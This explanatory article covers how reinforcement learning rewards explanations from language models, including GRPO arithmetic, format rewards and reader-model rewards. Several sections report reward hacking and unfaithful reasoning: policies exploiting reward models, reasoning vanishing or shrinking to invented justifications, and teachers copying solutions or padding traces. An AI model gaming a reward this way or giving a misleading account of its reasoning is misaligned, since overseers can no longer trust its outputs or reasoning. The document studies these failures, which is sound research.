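# How to reward language models for good explanations in reinforcement learning

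## What it means to reward an explanation

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, after the models have learned to write fluent text. The score usually depends only on the answer, for example whether a mathematics result matches the known one or a piece of code passes its tests. But most answers come with an explanation, which is text offered as grounds for the answer, such as a worked solution or a reason for a recommendation. Developers can score the explanation too, and what the model then learns to write depends heavily on how they define a good one.

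### The policy, the reward and the training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats this for each token that follows. The reward is a number assigned to the finished output. In the training loop Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy writes outputs for a set of prompts, each output receives a reward, and an optimiser uses the rewards to adjust the policy's parameters. The cycle then repeats with new outputs.

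The scorer can be a short program. For one of Lambert's example questions, the sum of the primes below 20, it finds the final number in the output and returns 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise. A program like this can't score an explanation of opportunity cost, so developers use a reward model, a separate model trained to give scores.

A reward of 0.7 means little by itself. It is a good result on a question where the policy usually gets 0.4 and a bad one where it usually gets 0.9. The optimiser therefore works with the advantage, which is how far an output did better or worse than usual: a positive advantage makes the output more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates "usual" with a second large model. Shao and colleagues removed that second model when they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization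 (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Under GRPO the policy answers the same question many times, and its own attempts supply the comparison:

advantage of an output = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards in the group are. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used groups of 16. Every token of an output receives that output's advantage. This matters for explanations because a reward computed from the last line alone still raises or lowers the probability of everything the policy wrote before it.

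Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too fast or too far. The first, clipping, compares an output's current probability with its probability when the policy sampled it, and gives no further credit for moving in the same direction once the ratio passes a set limit. The second is a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from that of a frozen earlier model, normally the one training started from. For each token, GRPO's penalty is *x* − log *x* − 1, where *x* is the frozen model's probability divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero if both models give the token a probability of 0.4, and about 0.19 if the policy has moved to 0.8. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* uses only 0.001 and also replaces the frozen model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

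Whether training needs a penalty for moving away from the starting model depends on where the reward comes from. A learned reward model is reliable on text similar to its training data, which the starting model typically produced, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy's output close to that data. A rule that compares a number with the known result doesn't depend on this similarity, and Lambert reports that many reasoning projects have switched the penalty off. Most rewards for explanations come from learned models, so the original argument for the penalty still applies to them.

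Scoring outputs by comparison has two side effects. If every output in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question, even if all the outputs were bad, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions where nearly all attempts get the same reward. A right answer gets an advantage of about 3.9 if it is the only one in a group of 16, but 1.0 if half the group is right. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this as a bias and drops the division. Lambert is less sure, because the policy may have the most to learn from a question that only one attempt solves.

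The division carries another risk for graded scores. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0, 1, 0 and 1, so if the hundredth of a point is noise in the scoring model, the policy trains on it as strongly as on a real difference in quality. This is a practical concern because *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) found that two common ways of training a reward model, regression and binary preferences, give good and bad explanations scores within a narrow range.

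### Before the answer, after it, or with the answer supplied

An explanation can stand in three places relative to the answer, and the same reward does different work in each.

Reasoning models write their reasoning before their answer. *DeepSeek-R1-Zero*, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, was prompted to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Because each token depends on the tokens before it, this reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought) can change the answer that follows, but it doesn't always. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut traces short and found that on some tasks the model's answer hardly changed, which suggests that the answer was determined before the reasoning began.

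A justification written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) trains a model to explain why a recommender system suggested an item, and the suggestion is already fixed when the model writes its explanation. Different parts of an output can also be rewarded differently. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a method called CREDO, in which the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its answer and then gives a confidence. The advantage for the reasoning and answer tokens comes from the answer's reward, while the advantage for the analysis tokens comes from how well the stated confidence fits the results.

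The third arrangement puts the correct answer in the prompt. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give their policy both the question and its solution and ask it to "connect the dots" for a student. They do so because training that rewards only correct answers stalls on any question the policy never solves, where every attempt scores zero. When the policy is given the solution, each explanation can receive a graded score from the start. However, the policy can then raise the student's score by passing along the solution the student is supposed to work out. This fault is known as leakage, and Cetin and colleagues add a second term to their reward to discourage it. There is also less reasoning for the explanation to report honestly, because the policy did not derive the answer.

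### Five meanings of quality

Correct form is the easiest property to score. The rules in *Shielded RecRL* reward explanations that are about 40 words long, contain keywords matching the user's interests, and use complete sentences with proper punctuation. Such a format reward does not require judging whether the stated reason is good, so an irrelevant reason of the right length can earn most of it.

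How useful an explanation is depends on its reader. In the work of Cetin and colleagues, the reader is a small language model, and the main part of the reward is the log probability that this model assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the intended readers are people judging whether a short text was written by a person or an AI, and an explanation is good to the extent that it makes a correct judgement more likely. The policy lists features to look for but gives no verdict, because readers tend to accept a verdict without examining the text.

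People, or models imitating them, express approval by comparing two texts and picking one. Approval is easy to collect and covers subjects that have no answer key. But it can differ sharply from usefulness. Shu and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which the decision aid that helped people most received the least favourable ratings.

An explanation is checkable if it helps a reader judge whether the solution is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this legibility and defines it as reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". Checkability differs from usefulness when the solution is wrong. A wrong solution set out in plain steps may mislead a reader who wants the answer, but a checker can find the faulty step and reject the solution.

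*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The worst case it describes is a judge who uses a model's prediction of reoffending and believes a plausible but false explanation of it. Reasoning traces can also be plausible but unfaithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues from earlier experiments that a trace can lay out a valid route to the answer and leave out the factors that determined the model's answer. Researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests can vary between tasks and models.

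Faithfulness is the hardest of the five to achieve by improving the others. A worked solution may be tidy, helpful, popular and easy to verify even though the model recalled the answer and wrote the steps for show. Yu and colleagues also describe the opposite case, where the answer depends on the reasoning but the reasoning is too vague for an outsider to check.

### One question, four outputs

An invented example shows how much the choice of reward matters. A policy is asked what an 80-euro coat costs after a shop takes 25 percent off and later raises the reduced price by 10 percent. The right answer is 66 euros. The policy writes four outputs, each with an explanation and a final answer on a separate line.

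Output A's explanation is that a quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves 60, and that a tenth of 60 must then be added. Its final answer is 66. Output B's explanation is that the two changes should be applied in the proper order, and its answer is also 66. Output C's explanation is only "the coat costs 66 euros". Output D uses the same method as A but contains a subtraction error, which gives 65 after the discount and a final answer of 71.50.

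An answer-only reward gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to the wrong one. Suppose instead that a reader model sees the question and the explanation without the final line, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to 66. These probabilities are also invented.

| Output | Answer-only reward | Advantage | Reader's probability of 66 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound reasoning, right answer | 1 | +0.58 | 0.90 | +0.84 |
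| B: vague reasoning, right answer | 1 | +0.58 | 0.30 | −1.15 |
| C: states the answer only | 1 | +0.58 | 0.99 | +1.14 |
| D: clear reasoning with a slip, wrong answer | 0 | −1.73 | 0.40 | −0.82 |

The answer-only rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each right answer receives 0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about +0.58. Training reinforces A, B and C equally. It penalizes all of D, including its method, three times as strongly because of one subtraction error.

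The reader's probabilities have a mean of 0.6475 and a standard deviation of about 0.301. A now scores well above B, which is what people want from an explanation reward. D also passes B, because a reader can sometimes correct D's slip but can do little with B's platitude. C scores highest because it had moved the answer into the explanation, so hiding the final line did not hide the answer. Adding the two rewards gives advantages of about +0.79 for A, −0.15 for B, +0.93 for C and −1.57 for D, so C still leads.

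The four would rank differently again under the other meanings of quality. If all of them use the required tags, a reward for form gives them equal scores and the policy learns nothing. A careful checker would accept A, reject D, and find no reasoning to check in C. A person in a hurry might well like D as much as A. Faithfulness can't be judged from the text alone. If the policy had arrived at 66 before it started writing A, A's steps are a reconstruction, whereas C at least gives no false account of how the policy got the answer.

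### Where the positions divide

Some developers conclude that they should reward only the right answer in the right format. DeepSeek-AI did this for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking, in which policies exploit learned reward models to raise their score without improving their work. Other researchers accept that risk and reward the explanation itself for helping another model, passing a verifier's check, gaining the approval of people or AI judges, or matching the model's own computation. There is also a case for leaving the reasoning trace unrewarded, so that people can still use it as evidence of what the model is doing.

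Much of the disagreement depends on two empirical questions. One is what an explanation reward adds to an answer-only reward. It would add little except new ways to cheat if training for right answers already produced clear reasoning that the model uses. Yu and colleagues found that such training does not reliably produce this kind of reasoning, and that adding an explanation reward improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy, though they worked with fairly small models.

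The other question is whether a model can replace the human reader. Developers want it to because reinforcement learning can produce too many outputs for people to score. *DeepSeek-R1-Zero* trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or more than five million outputs in total. Shu and colleagues spent four months collecting 21,263 decisions from volunteers, then trained a simulator on those decisions to do the scoring instead.

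## Rewarding the right answer in the right format

Training with an answer-only reward does not directly reward the explanation, even with the usual small format reward added. Papers often call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Developers who use it expect good reasoning to appear anyway, because outputs with good reasoning reach the right answer more often.

### The case for leaving the explanation unscored

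The main advantage of this reward is that persuasive writing doesn't affect the score. A learned reward model may score answers partly on tone, and training then reinforces whatever scores well. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that longer training against its preference-based reward could lead to reward hacking, so it used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Retraining a reward model also takes computing power and complicates the training process.

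DeepSeek-AI also suspected that human solutions are poor templates for reasoning because they often leave out reflection and checking, so rewarding the policy for reasoning like a person could hold it back. Trained with its reasoning unscored, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and reached 86.7 percent when researchers took the most common of several answers. Its outputs grew longer during training, and it began to check results and try other approaches, though no reward term directly rewarded these changes. An output that contains a correction of a mistake is more likely to end in the right answer, so training reinforces the checking along with the answer.

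This mechanism favours reasoning that raises accuracy, whether or not a person can follow it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. After the trace it gave only the final answer, so to prepare training data for the next version, DeepSeek-AI prompted another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write readable solutions from the traces. The method also requires questions whose answers a rule can check. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its mathematics data because their correctness is hard to determine, and it considers it difficult to build a dependable reward for writing tasks.

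### How much the format counts

Cetin and colleagues attribute a three-level reward to DeepSeek-R1: −1 for an output without the required format, −0.5 for a formatted output with a wrong answer, and +1 for a formatted output with a right one. *DeepSeek-R1* itself describes the sum of two equally weighted rewards. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and the output earns a format reward for putting the reasoning inside its tags. The three values are therefore safer to cite as Cetin and colleagues' account than as DeepSeek-AI's own.

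The two versions have slightly different effects at the start of training. Suppose a group has four outputs and correct format adds 1 point to the sum.

| Output | Three-level reward | Advantage | Sum of two rewards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format | −1 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Formatted, wrong | −0.5 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Formatted, wrong | −0.5 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Formatted, right | 1 | +1.67 | 2 | +1.41 |

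In this group, the three-level reward mildly discourages a wrong answer in the right format, while the sum neither encourages nor discourages it. The sum can also give credit for a right answer without the tags if the program can find it, whereas the three-level reward scores that answer −1, the same as gibberish.

Both differences disappear once every output has the right format, because GRPO then turns scores of −0.5 and 1 into the same advantages as scores of 1 and 2. From then on, only correctness affects the advantages. The score in either version never depends on what the policy writes between the tags.

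### Explanations of risky choices

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a reward can produce explanations worth reading. They studied how people choose between gambles, for example between a sure $27 and a gamble that pays $25 with 90 percent probability and $92 with 10 percent. Neural networks can predict these choices well but give little insight into why people make them. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to reason in writing and then estimate what share of people would pick each option. They used 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing.

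The main reward was 1 minus the absolute error. If 71 percent of people chose option B and the policy predicted 60 percent, it earned 0.89. It earned nothing if its two shares did not add up to 100 percent. The format reward added 0.25 for giving exactly one prediction in the requested data format and another 0.25 for placing the prediction after the reasoning. The policy earned the full 0.5 for format within the first few steps, so almost everything it learned afterwards came from the main reward.

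Reinforcement learning cut the mean squared error on the test problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the same model to output the shares with no reasoning, reached a similar error of 0.0144, and the difference was not significant. Fine-tuning took about 5 hours on one graphics processor, while reinforcement learning took 80 hours on four faster ones. Since the extra computation did not improve accuracy, it was worthwhile only if the explanations were useful.

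Twenty volunteers, nearly all of them graduate students or academics, compared traces from before and after training, with the predictions removed. They found the trained model's trace more reasonable in 61.5 percent of trials, which is above chance, but each person judged only ten pairs. Ratings from GPT-4.1, acting as an expert judge, rose slightly early in training, levelled off after about one pass through the data, and dipped towards the end. Prediction error kept falling after the ratings had levelled off.

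Swapping reasoning traces between the two models gives better evidence that the reasoning mattered. When the untrained model received the trained model's traces, its error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When the trained model had to continue from the untrained model's traces, its error rose from 0.0148 to 0.0695, so it lost all of its advantage. Traces from the supervised models gave the untrained model no such help. However, Zhu and colleagues deleted only the final formatted prediction, so any estimate already stated in words stayed in the trace. Some of the benefit could therefore come from leaked estimates.

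The content of the traces also depended on what the reward measured. When the policy was trained on human choices, its traces mostly discussed expected value (each payoff multiplied by its probability, then summed) and risk aversion. When the researchers replaced the human data with choices that always maximised expected value, the traces soon focused on calculating expected value. When the target was random numbers, the policy predicted 50 percent for everything and its reasoning often degenerated into multilingual gibberish, even though it had the same format reward throughout.

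Zhu and colleagues attribute much of their result to the model they started with. After the same training, the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had an error of 0.0526, compared with 0.0162 after supervised fine-tuning, and it did not compare expected values properly in its traces. They suspect that reinforcement learning mainly draws out ideas a model already has. A model built before Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people treat gains, losses and probabilities, would probably not have discovered the theory this way.

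Training was also fragile. Under the original GRPO algorithm, the policy settled on one repetitive expected-value calculation and predicted 50 percent every time, which satisfies both format rules. Several other reward functions failed to fix this, but removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation worked.

None of this shows that people decide the way the traces describe. A forecast of what a crowd will choose can be accurate even if it is wrong about their motives.

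### A theorem about training data

Gemma's failure raises the question of when answer-only training produces reasoning. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) answer it for one artificial task in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The model sees the links of two separate chains, each with *n* points, and a starting point on one of them. It must name the last point of that chain. It writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that point is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every case in a single step, so the model needs to write intermediate points.

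The reward does not require good reasoning, which here means following the links forward one by one. A model that mostly steps backwards along the right chain, and occasionally forwards, eventually reaches the correct end and gets the same reward. Training still leads to the direct route if some examples are easy. If a fraction *c* of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, then within a training time of order *n*²/(*c*ε²), each step the model writes is a correct step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, from any starting point. The proof also requires all other examples to start far from the end, a condition that Ran-Milo and colleagues believe is unnecessary.

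Without easy examples, the result reverses. If every training example starts more than a certain fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's outputs stay within ε of the untrained model's for a time that grows exponentially with *n*. An untrained model that starts far from the end will almost certainly jump elsewhere before it arrives, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Its chance of being rewarded is therefore close to one half and barely depends on any single step. When the model starts a step or two from the end, moving forward makes a noticeable difference to the reward. The model uses the same weights at every point in the chain, so what it learns near the end also works from further back.

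The proof covers a much simplified model:

- It has one attention layer, without the usual softmax function, and it writes only points on the chains, never the same one twice in a row.
- It begins with a slight preference for moving forward over moving backward, a real chance of switching chains, and no preference for particular points.
- Training follows the exact gradient in continuous time and changes only the attention weights.

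In further experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications and saw the same pattern. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. When trained only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9 percent of test problems at that level. Training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2 percent, and a mix that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6 percent. Training only on very easy problems did not work. In a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, an AI annotator found that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back and then calculated forward along it.

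This is good evidence that useful reasoning can emerge without being rewarded directly, but it comes from tasks where the model has to work through the steps to find the answer. Yu and colleagues' shortened traces suggest that a model can sometimes answer without those steps, in which case rewarding the answer does little to preserve the reasoning.

### Empty reasoning that still earns the reward

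Predicting which research idea will succeed appears to be such a task. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) gave models a research goal and two competing methods, and asked which had scored better on a published benchmark. The reward was +3 for a right prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus two format scores of +0.5 or −0.5 each, one for the reasoning tag and one for a marker before the answer. A wrong prediction therefore scored −2 if both parts of the format were correct and −4 if neither was.

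Some of their Qwen3-8B training runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and one used Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained some of the models on example reasoning, including a set of only 170 pairs with explanations taken from published papers. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25 percent.

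| Training | Accuracy | What happened to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answer only | 77.10% | Not requested |
| DAPO alone | 72.73% | Disappeared; later, a few repeated sentences |
| Paper-based examples, then DAPO | 71.35% | Stayed coherent |
| Paper-based examples, then Dr. GRPO | 71.35% | Shrank to superficial reasons |

Partway through training with DAPO alone, the model stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format reward. The researchers then penalized outputs under 600 characters and strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. After that, the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction, which made its output longer but no more informative.

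The model with coherent reasoning and the one with superficial reasoning had exactly the same accuracy, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to check the reasoning. The superficial model claimed, for example, that one idea was better because it was more recent, though neither description contained a date. On 1,750 pairs assembled by another team, the superficial model was more accurate, with 67.49 percent against 61.83 percent. Mule and colleagues judged the traces by inspection and did not count how many were coherent, so the frequency of each fault is unknown.

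A supervised model that wrote no reasoning had the highest accuracy on the main test. This suggests that the reasoning was lost so easily because it did little to increase the accuracy reward.

### When length and punctuation are the whole reward

A stricter test of form is to remove the answer from the reward altogether. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 2,000 medical prompts with PPO and scored each response on four features of its text:

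- Length earned the number of words divided by 50, up to a maximum of 1.
- Lexical diversity earned the number of different words divided by the total number of words.
- At least one sentence-ending punctuation mark earned 0.3.
- Fewer than five words cost 0.3.

The total could not fall below 0.01. The sentence "Sudden chest pain after exercise often needs urgent medical attention." has ten words, all different, and a full stop, so it scores 0.2 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.5. Changing "often" to "never" makes the sentence false but doesn't change the score. The diversity term also penalizes clear technical writing, since an explanation of insulin that repeats the word "insulin" scores lower than one that varies its vocabulary.

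On 100 held-out prompts, average length rose from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens, the diversity measure from 0.42 to 0.55, and the number of sentences per response from 2.1 to 4.6. The policy learned roughly the behavior the reward favored. The rewards Mishra and colleagues report are harder to reconcile with their formula. The averages began near 0.01 and later settled around 0.5, but under the formula even the ten-word sentence above earns 1.5, and a reward of 0.01 would require an almost empty response. Either the formula or the reported curve seems to be incomplete.

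Neither the reward nor the evaluation measured medical correctness. The researchers compared responses to five prompts by hand and noticed no obvious loss of accuracy, but they did not run a medical benchmark or ask clinicians to assess the responses. They acknowledge that a long, varied and wrong explanation could score highly, and they do not claim that the model is safe or reliable. Some of the longer answers do look more useful, such as one that gives stroke symptoms as a checklist instead of a long paragraph, but it is unknown whether the extra advice was right. Better organisation may also make medical errors more dangerous, because it makes them look more trustworthy.

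Some developers instead reward similarity to a reference text. This at least brings in content from a trusted source, but it belongs with rewards for approval.

### What a format reward is good for

The program that checks an answer has to find it first. If it misses a right answer because of the layout, the policy receives a low score for reasoning that worked. Tags help the program find the answer, and they also let developers treat parts of an output differently. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward model for safety scored the reasoning as well.

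Some formal properties are valuable in themselves. To stop the policy from mixing languages, DeepSeek-AI rewarded it for the share of words in its trace that were in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss because people find such traces more readable. The trade is reasonable because the reward directly measures what readers want. Length is a worse target, since readers want a longer explanation only if the extra words add information.

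A format reward is therefore safest for requirements that the policy can meet completely, such as placing one prediction after the reasoning. Once every output meets the requirement, the reward no longer affects the advantages and leaves nothing to exploit. The substance of the explanation has to come from another source. Mule and colleagues found that the example reasoning helped more than the tags or the 600-character minimum, but its benefit held under DAPO and not under Dr. GRPO.

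## Rewarding explanations that help another model reach the answer

One way to reward an explanation for its substance rather than its style is to give it to a second model and check whether it helps that model answer the question. Fluent but empty prose then gets little reward. Developers also need only questions with known answers, not examples of ideal explanations. The score is usually graded, because an explanation can raise the second model's probability of the right answer by a little or a lot. The weakness is that the quickest way to help the second model is to state the answer, as output C showed in the coat example.

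### Rewarding useful facts

*Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of this reward to train a policy to supply facts for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The policy wrote a relevant statement, and a separate question-answering model read the statement together with the question. For a riddle about something that causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers, the policy wrote that garlic is a strong-smelling food.

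The policy first learned to imitate statements written by GPT-3. Liu and colleagues then trained it with PPO, using a reward that compares the reader with and without the statement:

reward = ½ × [tanh(lead with the statement) − tanh(lead without it)]

The lead is the reader's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any wrong answer. Tanh squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. A statement that moves the lead from −1 to 1 changes the reader's choice from wrong to right and earns 0.76. Moving the lead from 1 to 2 earns only 0.10, because the reader had already chosen correctly.

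On the validation questions of five datasets used in training, the reader's average accuracy was 55.1 percent alone, 57.0 percent with statements from the imitation stage, and 60.4 percent with statements from the fully trained policy. On four datasets that the policy had never seen, its statements raised the reader's accuracy from 39.6 to 41.5 percent, while statements from GPT-3, a model about 16 times larger than the policy, raised it to 45.0 percent.

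Liu and colleagues also checked whether the policy had merely learned the quirks of one reader. Its statements helped every other question-answering model they tried, including one four times the policy's size. This is good evidence against tricks that work on a single reader, but only weak evidence against leakage, since a statement that gives away the answer would help any reader.

A statement can also help a reader without being true. Three language-processing researchers judged 64 percent of the selected statements factually correct and 25 percent incorrect. They found 58 percent helpful for reasoning about the question and 24 percent harmful. Their judgements of helpfulness followed the reader's results fairly closely. They rated 84 percent of the statements that corrected the reader's answer as helpful.

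Later rewards still use a reader model, but the policy writes something longer, such as a worked explanation or, in the transfer reward RLTR, a reasoning trace.

### A teacher that already has the solution

The policy of Liu and colleagues did not see the correct answer, so it could reveal the answer only by finding or guessing it. Cetin and colleagues train teachers that have the full solution in their prompt, and design much of the reward to stop them from passing it on.

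The teachers are meant to produce training data. Developers often collect a strong model's reasoning traces and fine-tune a weaker model, the student, to write similar ones, a process called distillation. Rewarding a model for solving problems does not directly favour traces that a student can learn from. Sakana AI, which developed the method, compares its teachers to human instructors, who don't have to rediscover a theorem before they explain it.

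To score an explanation, the training program arranges the text to look like the student's own work, with the question first, then the explanation as the reasoning, then the known solution. The program then reads off the probability that the student assigns to each token, so the student doesn't have to generate any text.

Let *q* be the question, *e* the explanation and *s* the solution. *T* and *S* are the token probabilities of the teacher and the student. The reward has two parts:

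*U* = avg log *S*(*s* | *q*, *e*) + α × min log *S*(*s* | *q*, *e*)

*D* = avg KL[*T*(*e* | *q*, *s*) ‖ *S*(*e* | *q*)] + α × max KL[*T*(*e* | *q*, *s*) ‖ *S*(*e* | *q*)]

reward = *U* − λ*D*

*U* measures how much probability the student assigns to the solution given the explanation. Its average and minimum are taken over the solution's tokens. *D* measures how surprising the explanation itself is to a student given only the question and the explanation so far. For each token, it compares the student's probabilities with those of the teacher, which is also given the solution. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01, and give a penalty of −1 to outputs that lack the required tags or run too long. They also use GRPO's usual KL penalty, which is separate from the KL divergence in *D*.

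One of their problems shows why the first part is not enough. The task is to calculate how many sheets of paper are needed to print *N* pages on both sides. The solution is to add 1 to *N*, divide by 2 and drop any remainder. A useful explanation might show that 5 pages need 3 sheets and 4 pages need 2, so the program must divide by 2 and round up. A useless one copies the solution into the space for reasoning. The numbers below are invented.

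| Explanation | Average and minimum log probability | *U* | Average and maximum KL | *D* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works through examples | −0.20 and −3.0 | −0.23 | 0.05 and 1.0 | 0.06 | −0.41 |
| Copies the solution | −0.02 and −1.0 | −0.03 | 0.40 and 6.0 | 0.46 | −1.41 |

The copy scores better than the worked explanation on *U*, because a student that has just read the solution gives it a high probability. It scores worse on *D*. The teacher has the text it is copying, so it gives each next token a probability of almost 1, and the divergence at that token is close to −log of the student's probability. The divergence is about 0.1 for a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.9, and about 3 for one to which it gives 0.05. A student with only the question gives a low probability to a finished solution at the start of the reasoning, so the copy contains many tokens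 with high divergence. The worked explanation can still end by stating the answer, because by then the student gives the answer a high probability.

When Cetin and colleagues set λ to zero, the teacher learned to copy the solution. For the printing problem, it reproduced the solution's text, code and closing notes as its explanation. Students trained on such explanations averaged 34.10 percent on three benchmarks, down from 39.17 percent before training. A new question comes with no solution to copy, and the explanations had given the students no example of how to find one.

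The minimum and maximum terms ensure that one bad token still affects the reward in a long text. Suppose a single leap in the reasoning has a divergence of 6. It adds 0.06 to the average in a trace of 100 tokens, but only 0.006 if the teacher pads the trace to 1,000 tokens. The maximum adds another 0.06 at either length. With α set to zero, which removes the minimum and maximum terms, the teacher learned to pad its traces. They grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's, and for the printing problem the teacher repeatedly checked the same small values of *N*. Students trained on these traces averaged 47.43 percent, compared with 49.50 percent under the full reward.

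The second part of the reward penalizes whatever the student finds improbable, and a necessary idea that is new to the student can look as improbable as a copied answer. A teacher can make such an idea less surprising by leading up to it, as a good explanation should. But because *D* measures familiarity, not logical validity, it may penalize a familiar mistake less than an unfamiliar correct step.

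### What the students learned

Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems, then fine-tuned students on its unedited explanations. The comparison students learned from traces that the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 produced for the same problems. Bespoke Labs had prepared those traces and used another model to clean them up. The scores are averages over three benchmarks: AIME 2024, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

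| Training data for the student | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.17 | 53.23 |
| 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.37 | 65.60 |
| 1,000 explanations from the teacher | 47.43 | 71.37 |
| About 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.60 | 71.47 |
| About 17,000 explanations from the teacher | 49.50 | 73.23 |

A small teacher thus matched or beat a far larger model as a source of training data, even for students more than four times its size. The advantage was largest with 1,000 examples. With the full data, it was 2.9 points for the 7B student, and some of that could be chance. Each student had one attempt per question, so the 7B student's lead on AIME, 23.3 against 20.0 percent, is a single problem out of 30. On a set of coding problems, the 7B student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did slightly better, 36.1 against 34.6 percent.

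In its announcement, Sakana AI reports different averages for the 7B students, 26.3 and 18.9 percent, and doesn't explain the difference. It also says that training the 32B student took less than a day on a single compute node.

Developers also use distillation to prepare a model for ordinary answer-only training, which they call a cold start. Cetin and colleagues gave 7B models several kinds of preparation, followed by the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers:

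| Preparation before answer-only training | Average afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 40.77 |
| Raw traces from a 7B model trained to solve problems | 38.60 |
| The same traces, edited by GPT-4.1-mini | 43.93 |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 48.30 |
| Explanations from the teacher | 50.53 |

The second row comes closest to comparing rewards for answers with rewards for explanations, since both teachers had 7 billion parameters and started from the same model. The gap is large, at almost 12 points, but the teacher rewarded for explanations also had the solutions in its prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of seeing the solutions. Most of the winning model's ability also came from the preparation, since answer-only training raised its average by only one point and lowered its science score from 42.4 to 40.9 percent.

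Another experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. Before reinforcement learning began, the teacher wrote 16 explanations for every question with the solution in view. Cetin and colleagues ranked the 16 by reward, made one dataset from the top-ranked explanations, another from those ranked second, and so on, and trained a student on each. The correlation between a dataset's rank and its student's performance was over 0.89. The explanations came from the same model and answered the same questions, so the reward was tracking a quality of the explanations that helped students learn.

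Before reinforcement learning, the top-ranked dataset already produced 90 percent of the improvement that students got from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Students averaged about 46 percent with this dataset, compared with 49.5 percent after reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving a model the solution and selecting its best explanations. Larger models also contributed to the teacher's training, because it had learned its format from reworked DeepSeek-R1 traces and was scored by a student that had been trained on such traces too.

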